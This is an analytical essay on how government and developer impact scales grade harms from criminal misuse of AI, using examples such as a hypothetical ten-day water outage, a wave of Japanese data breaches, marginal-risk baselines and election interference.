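The quickest way to turn people and time into a grade is to multiply them. Peterson (2026) helped to introduce a score of this kind for attacks on operational technology. Specialists rate the severity, reach and duration of an incident from 1 to 10, and the score is:

impact = severity × reach × duration ÷ 100

The scale is meant to give journalists and politicians a score between 0 and 10 that they can use within 12 hours, whereas the Cyber Monitoring Centre takes 30 days or more. It was created partly because of an incident in Muleshoe, Texas, where attackers made a water tank overflow. By Peterson's account, the tank spilled a couple of swimming pools' worth of water, yet the incident became a major news story and the subject of a congressional hearing. Muleshoe scores 0.0, compared with 2.9 for the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, 3.7 for Jaguar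 Land Rover, and 3.9 for the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the US east coast.

An incident has to rate highly on all three factors to get a high score. A national blackout rated 10 for severity and 10 for reach but only 1 for duration would score 1 out of 10, but the British indicators put a national loss of electricity for any period at the top level. The formula also treats reach and duration as interchangeable, so an incident rated 4 for reach and 6 for duration scores the same as an equally severe one rated 6 and 4. Peterson intends the score for the public and expects specialists to want more detail. A threat modeller would need at least the three separate ratings.

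### Half a million people without water for ten days

Suppose a criminal group uses an AI system to help it attack a water company, and 500,000 people lose their piped water for ten days, or 5 million person-days. HM Government records an outage of similar size in 2007, when a flood shut down the Mythe treatment works and left 350,000 people without drinking water for 17 days, or nearly 6 million person-days. By comparison, the attack in Braham would have caused only about 110 person-days of disruption even if all 1,800 or so residents had lost their water for the full 90 minutes.

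An assessor would have to estimate the deaths, which might occur among frail people in care homes or among patients whose treatment the hospitals postponed. Twenty deaths would put the attack at level 2 (limited) on the British scale.

If each day without water costs the economy £50 per person in lost work, closed businesses and emergency supplies, the total cost is £250 million, which is level 3 (moderate). Any figure from £20 to £200 per person per day would give the same level, so the assessor doesn't need a precise one.

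Grading the lost service is harder because there is no published indicator for water, and the 2020 indicators for other services give contradictory results. Under the electricity indicators, the outage would be level 3 by the number of people affected, but a regional loss lasting more than a week is level 5. Even if everyone in the area also lost healthcare, that would be only about 0.7% of the population, which is below the lowest healthcare indicator.

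A threat modeller could instead use a simple grid. The levels in this one are invented:

| People without water | Up to 1 day | More than 1 day, up to 7 | More than 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| more than 1 million | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The first column ends at one day because that is roughly when alternative supplies should have arrived. A grid for payments or telecommunications would need different time limits, depending on how long people can manage with only cash or without a phone signal.

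On this grid, the ten-day outage is at level 4. Now compare it with an attack that cuts off 5 million people for one day:

| | 500,000 people for ten days | 5 million people for one day |
|---|---|---|
| Person-days | 5 million | 5 million |
| Deaths (assumed) | 20: level 2 | 5: level 1 |
| Cost at £50 per person per day | £250 million: level 3 | £250 million: level 3 |
| Lost service | level 4 | level 3 |

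The two attacks are equal in person-days and in money, but they would affect people very differently. Most households can get through a day with bottled water and what is in the fridge, and a hospital may have enough water in its tanks. By the tenth day, the tanks would have long since run dry unless tankers kept refilling them, and poor sanitation would have become a health risk.

The longer outage could also lead officials to evacuate people, while hardly anyone would leave home because of a one-day outage. In the 2020 indicators, 20,000 people evacuated over three days was a level 4 impact. Evacuating 4% of the 500,000 would reach that level and involve 50 times as many people as the best American estimate for a cyberattack on infrastructure.

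The wider, one-day outage is worse in other ways. At 10 litres per person per day, both attacks require 50 million litres of emergency water in total, but the one-day outage requires all of it on the first day, and many people would get none before their taps came back on. It would also hit roughly ten times as many hospitals at once, leaving fewer nearby that could take their patients. If most of those hospitals had no water reserve, the one-day outage might well kill more people than the ten-day one. An assessor would need to check the assumption about hospital tanks on which the table's death tolls depend.

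"Ten days" needs a definition too. Water companies reconnect customers in stages, so the number without water falls over time. If all 500,000 people lost their supply at once and the company reconnected them at a steady rate over ten days, the total would be about 2.5 million person-days, compared with 5 million if everyone were without water for the full ten days. A scenario should state whether its duration ends when the first or the last customers get their water back.

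The ten-day attack scores 2, 3 and 4, so it is rated moderate overall if the rule is to average the scores and significant if the rule is to take the highest. Without the service score, it could not be rated higher than moderate under either rule.

### What an evaluator should test

The service grid shows that one attack depends on reach and the other on duration, and an AI system might help with either. An evaluator who knew only that each attack would cost £250 million would have no reason to test for them differently.

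For the wide outage, the evaluator mainly needs to know whether a model lets one group attack many water systems at the same time. England has several large regional water companies, so an attack affecting 5 million people might involve more than one. Success against one simulated network is little evidence of this ability, so the evaluator would need to run the model against several networks with different equipment and defences, and record how much human help it needed for each. A model that needed weeks of an expert's attention on every network would let a group attack far fewer networks at once than a model that could work on ten unaided.

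A test for the long outage has to continue after the attack succeeds. Most tests stop when the model reaches its objective, such as taking control of a simulated plant. That is too early. In the attack on Braham, the attackers affected a pump, but the workers had a backup and the plant was running again within two hours. A test that ended when the pump failed would have given the same result for a 90-minute outage as for a ten-day one.

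A more informative test would include defenders who try to restore the service, using the backups and manual controls a real company would have. The evaluator would measure how long the service stayed down. If this is too expensive, water engineers could estimate the recovery time from a description of the damage. They are likely to judge this better than AI researchers, and no one would have to publish the details of an attack.

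The same measurements can help show how much the model adds to an attack's severity. Suppose a group could cut off water to 500,000 people for 12 hours without AI, and for ten days with it. The model has then raised the attack from level 2 to level 4 on the invented grid. If the group could have caused the ten-day outage without AI, the attack is at level 4 either way, and the model has not made it more severe.

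## Which harms from AI misuse do these scales miss or misgrade?

A ten-day water outage is fairly easy to place on an impact scale because it has a beginning and an end, it happens in one country, and an assessor can count the people affected. Many harms from AI misuse lack at least one of these features, so an assessor who has every fact right can still give them a misleading grade.

### A thousand small attacks

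Suppose criminals use an AI system to attack 1,000 firms, and each attack costs £5 million. On the British scale each attack is minor, because the lowest cost band runs up to £10 million. Together they cost £5 billion, which is level 4 (significant). Officials who score one event at a time would probably leave all 1,000 out of the register.

Something similar happened in Japan in the autumn of 2026, when the number of reports companies sent to the privacy regulator about unauthorised access to personal data rose about fivefold, from 10 a day in September to 52 a day in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 reports for September, and Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives 830 for the October period. Many of the attackers probably used AI tools to find and exploit weaknesses, though neither article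 estimates how many.

Of the 830 October breaches, 588 involved fewer than 100,000 people each, which is small by the standards of data theft. Another 220 presumably involved between 100,000 and 1 million, 18 involved between 1 million and 10 million, and only four exposed the data of more than 10 million.

A threshold of 100,000 people would exclude little of the exposed data but most of the disrupted organisations, so whether the small breaches matter depends on which of these the assessor counts. The four largest breaches exposed at least 40 million people's data between them. If the 588 smallest affected 10,000 people each on average, they exposed only about 6 million people's data. But they make up 71% of the reports, and each report means an organisation had to investigate, warn its customers and repair its systems.

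Small events are also hard to add up. The regulator's total since April is about 260 million people, roughly twice Japan's population, because it counts many people more than once. Someone whose address leaks for the fifth time may lose very little, but someone whose address leaks from a shop and whose medical records leak from a hospital may be worse off than either leak alone would suggest. Reports can also outnumber attacks, since one attack on a cloud provider can expose data from many of its customers.

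Japanese politicians nevertheless treated the breaches as one emergency. *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the ruling party's description of "a state of emergency in cyber space". Xinhua reports that by the end of October the government was preparing a package of emergency countermeasures.

There is a reasonable case for leaving small losses out of a risk register. Police, insurers and companies' own staff deal with such losses every day, and a register exists for the events that overwhelm them. The UK government removed serious and organised crime from its register in 2023 and now treats it as a chronic risk, although it put the cost at £37 billion a year or more, which would be catastrophic as a single event.

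This defence works best when small events happen steadily. A thousand break-ins spread over ten years is about two a week, which specialist recovery firms could probably handle. A thousand in a fortnight is about 71 a day, and many victims would have to wait for help.

One repair is to grade the total harm over a fixed period as well as the harm from each event. The assessor then has to decide which events to count together. A broad group such as "AI-assisted crime" might reach the top band every year, while a narrow one such as "AI-assisted break-ins at dental practices" never would. An AI developer could sensibly group everything that people do with one model, because the same safeguards apply to all of it. A government might prefer to group the attacks that exploit one software flaw, because a single fix would stop them.

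### Harm without an end date

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates incidents one at a time, so, according to its notes, it misses harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs.

The UK government deals with this by dividing risks into acute and chronic. An acute risk is a bounded event that needs an emergency response, such as a fire or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life over years. Only acute risks get an impact score from 1 to 5. The government lists the evolving impact of AI as chronic, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

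The five levels suit chronic risks badly because the grade depends on how long the assessor counts the losses. If AI-assisted fraud costs a country £3 million a day, the loss is level 1 after one day, level 4 after a year (£1.1 billion) and level 5 after ten years (£11 billion).

A total also doesn't show whether losses are growing. If the daily loss doubled every year, the cost would exceed £10 billion in the fifth year alone, whereas no single year would come close if the daily loss stayed flat. Threat modellers could therefore give a rate and a trend, such as "£3 million a day, doubling yearly", and say when the yearly cost would enter each band.

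The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, was the country's first assessment designed for long-term risks. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science identified 26 of them, ranging from plant pests to reliance on global supply chains, but chose not to score them. The analysis argues that the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for systemic and enduring risks.

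Officials first reviewed the evidence on each risk's current state and asked academics and other departments to challenge it. They then used workshops and existing government scenarios to explore how the risk might develop. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. They described each risk in a few pages, with examples of who is vulnerable and what might help.

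The AI entry focuses on the most capable general-purpose systems. It covers misuse, including fraud, disinformation and child sexual abuse material, as well as biased decisions, job losses and a shrinking tax base. It warns that openly available models could make less sophisticated attackers more capable in the short term. Its longer-term uncertainties include how many jobs will be lost and whether countries will enter an AI arms race.

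The entry's map connects AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic, including organised crime and the dominance of global technology companies. The two acute risks are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The concern about the latter is that someone could use AI to design a biological weapon.

Organisations can use the analysis to write their own scenarios by choosing several chronic risks, imagining how these might combine, and tracing the consequences up to 20 years ahead. In officials' example, AI-designed ransomware makes attacks more frequent and more severe. Firms try to hire more people to defend their systems, but too few workers have the skills, so many firms remain exposed. A list of separate emergencies could easily miss this, because a shortage of skilled workers is not an event. But the exercise gives firms no way to compare the severity of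 the result with that of an emergency such as a flood.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios that the office first developed in 2023. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the five scenarios range from slower progress and less disruption than expected to rapid progress with strong economic growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks". Officials can use them to check whether a policy would work in each future, but not to estimate how much harm to expect.

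The two lists aren't completely separate. Whenever officials update the register, the department responsible for an acute risk must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in it and make it worse. For example, the department that scores a cyberattack on a water company has to consider whether AI makes the attack more likely or more damaging. The UK government points out that AI can automate the launch of cyberattacks, which makes them faster and allows less skilled people to carry them out.

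This is a good rule, and AI developers could copy it by asking how a model changes each emergency that a government already plans for. But the published rating is a single number, so readers cannot tell how much of it comes from AI. The rule also applies only when AI worsens an acute risk, and a steady £3 million a day in fraud might never be listed as one.

Other parts of government may cover AI risks more fully. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces an official answer about an AI risk register kept by the UK's science and technology department. The register covers national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems.

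### Counting across borders

British scores mainly reflect harm inside the UK, so if criminals used a British company's AI model to attack hospitals in another country, most of the deaths would presumably not count towards the human welfare score.

Regulators of physical hazards can assess risk within the area a hazard could affect. In the US nuclear industry, according to Koessler and colleagues, the limit on risk to individuals considers people within one mile of a power plant, and the limit on risk to society considers the population within 50 miles. Harm from AI misuse has no such radius, since a cyberattack can reach any connected system.

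A worldwide count raises the question of how to treat countries of different sizes. The British bands for deaths are fixed numbers, but another country might adjust them to its own population. HM Government already used shares of the population in its 2020 indicators for lost healthcare. If the bands for deaths worked in the same way, an attack that killed 150 people would get these grades:

| Country | Approximate population | Equivalent deaths in the UK | Level |
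|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 1.4 million | 7,300 | 5 (catastrophic) |
| UK | 68 million | 150 | 3 (moderate) |
| US | 340 million | 30 | 2 (limited) |
| India | 1.45 billion | 7 | 1 (minor) |

The adjusted grades make sense as a measure of strain. An attack of this size would strain Estonia's few hospitals and small government far more than India's. Similarly, a loss of £1 billion is about 0.03% of the UK's yearly output but roughly 3% of Estonia's.

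The adjusted grades are indefensible as a measure of how bad an attack is, because an AI developer who used them would treat the killing of 150 people in India as minor. A developer needs fixed bands for the worldwide toll, but could add a separate grade for strain on the worst-hit country. This second grade would be high for an attack that cripples a small state without killing many people.

Some international scales avoid the problem by measuring the hazard itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency's seven-level scale for nuclear accidents grades large releases by how much radioactive material escapes, so a release of a given size gets the same level in Estonia as in India. AI misuse has no comparable physical quantity. WHO's pandemic assessment instead has each country compare an outbreak with its own past, so nobody can add the national grades together.

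The scale in the MIT survey of AI risks is closer to what a developer needs because its limits for deaths and money are the same in every country. However, its second-highest band is very wide.

Any worldwide count would also depend on national reporting. Even the Japanese breach figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, as Xinhua notes. A country that doesn't require firms to report breaches might appear to have hardly any, so a developer who relied on official totals would underestimate the harm there.

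### What the AI added

Even a perfect count of the harm would not show how much of it came from the AI system. Suppose criminals have a 2% chance of disabling a country's main card-payment system in the next two years, at a cost of £2 billion. AI could make this worse in several ways:

| | Chance in two years | Cost | Impact level | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2% | £2 billion | 4 | £40 million |
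| AI doubles the chance | 4% | £2 billion | 4 | £80 million |
| AI makes the attack four times as costly | 2% | £8 billion | 4 | £160 million |
| AI makes the attack ten times as costly | 2% | £20 billion | 5 | £400 million |

If AI doubles the chance of an attack from 2% to 4%, the impact level stays the same, as it should. But the likelihood score doesn't change either, because both figures fall in the British 1–5% band. The attack stays in the same box on the grid although the expected harm has doubled.

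If AI doubled the likelihood of an attack, the attack would often stay in the same likelihood band. Each of the middle bands covers roughly a fivefold range, so a doubling moves a risk into the next band only about 43% of the time (log 2 ÷ log 5), if risks are spread evenly across the logarithmic scale.

The impact scale can fail to reflect AI's contribution even when AI makes an attack larger. An attack that costs £8 billion is still at level 4, which extends to £10 billion, although AI has added £120 million to the expected cost. That is three times what AI would add by doubling the chance of an attack.

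The obvious fix is to keep the numbers behind the grades and subtract the estimate without AI from the estimate with it. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the difference in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more additional deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. The difference can be negative. If the payment company used the same AI model to find and fix its own weaknesses, the chance of a successful attack might fall below 2%.

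The subtraction depends on the baseline, which is the situation without the model. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers use different baselines, including human performance, which makes their claims about marginal risk inconsistent. Suppose the chance of the attack is 2% with no AI, 5% with the models already on the market and 6% with a new model added. The new model's developer can truthfully say that it adds one percentage point, even though AI as a whole has added four.

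It is also unclear whether the baseline should include the company's own earlier models, or the models its competitors are expected to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting expected models could encourage every company to be reckless, because each would reason that its rivals are about to create the same danger and its own release adds almost nothing. To prevent this, a developer could report the increase over a world without AI as well as over what is already available.

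Another approach is to check whether the harm would have happened without the model, which lawyers call the "but-for" test. Koessler and colleagues treat this as the minimum that a causation rule should require. They suggest a limit might cover only direct effects, which would include harm by malicious users but not harm to workers whom AI replaces.

The but-for test can miss a model's contribution to harm when attackers have several models to choose from. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models and a criminal uses one of them to shut down the payment system. Without that model, the criminal would have used another, so the harm would have happened anyway. The same is true of each of the three models, although the attack would have been impossible if all three had been unavailable. An assessor can avoid this problem by asking whether the harm would have happened without any of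 the comparable models. This would show that the models together made the attack possible, but not how much any one company should do about it.

### Elections, fear and trust

Expected costs are of little use for grading a harm that nobody knows how to price, such as interference in democratic processes. The UK government added this risk to its register in July 2026. The entry, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, covers attacks on election infrastructure, intimidation of candidates or voters, leaks of hacked information, a deteriorating online information space, and foreign involvement in any of these. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) describes the risk as one of seven new ones and links it to new measures against improper political donations.

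None of the seven British dimensions of harm concerns elections directly. An assessor would probably have to score a manipulated election mainly under behaviour, which includes public outrage, and perhaps under security or international relations. Outrage is a poor measure of this harm because an attempt that reaches the newspapers but changes no votes could cause far more of it than an undetected one that changes the result.

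The same government, however, treats disinformation as a chronic risk, with its own entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* that officials describe but do not score. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) likewise discusses deepfakes (realistic AI-made forgeries) among the country's longer-term challenges, because they could divide communities and lower trust in public institutions. The boundary between acute and chronic risks is hard to defend here, since the new acute entry includes a deteriorating information space, which has no clear beginning or end.

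Assessors have good reason to describe such harms without scoring them. A level 3 for damaged trust looks like a measurement but may reflect little more than the assessor's politics. Scoring can also produce odd results. The MIT survey's scale, for example, puts election interference at the same level as a loss of $10,000. MIT's incident tracker grades even epistemic harm, or damage to people's ability to know what is true, on five levels, but this does not make such harm comparable with deaths or financial losses.

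People may ignore harms that are left unscored. If a developer ranks scenarios by their highest score, an unscored harm has the same effect on the ranking as a score of zero. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators and companies could start with harms that are relatively easy to measure, such as deaths. They add that disinformation and societal disruption should not be neglected even though they are harder to measure, but that someone has to develop suitable measures first.

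A partial solution is to count the parts of these harms that have natural units. Suppose a forged video of a candidate reaches 3 million voters shortly before an election, and the margin of victory is 20,000 votes. Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so just over 10,000 voters, or about 1 in 300 of those who saw the video, could change the result by switching. With a margin of 2 million votes, a third of them would have to switch. The same forgery is therefore much more dangerous in a close election, though this calculation doesn't measure how many people the video persuaded.

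Fear is easier to grade when it changes what people do. Suppose an AI-generated rumour about poisoned tap water leads 200,000 people to stop using their taps for three days. The water is safe and nobody falls ill, so the score for deaths is zero. But the rumour has caused 600,000 person-days without tap water, which an assessor could grade on the same grid as a real outage. This would also avoid the flaw in the US distress index, which gives no weight to fear unless an event kills, injures or displaces someone. Fear that doesn't change behaviour would still need a description.

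Loss of trust is the hardest of these harms to quantify. Surveys can show that fewer people trust elections than a year ago, but they rarely show why. The UK government expects that AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust, especially among people affected by job losses, and AI may have caused some of those losses. To grade the damage from misuse, an assessor would have to separate it from the effects of ordinary, lawful uses of AI and from everything else that happened that year. In a written assessment, the assessor can set out the possible explanations and how strong the evidence is for each.
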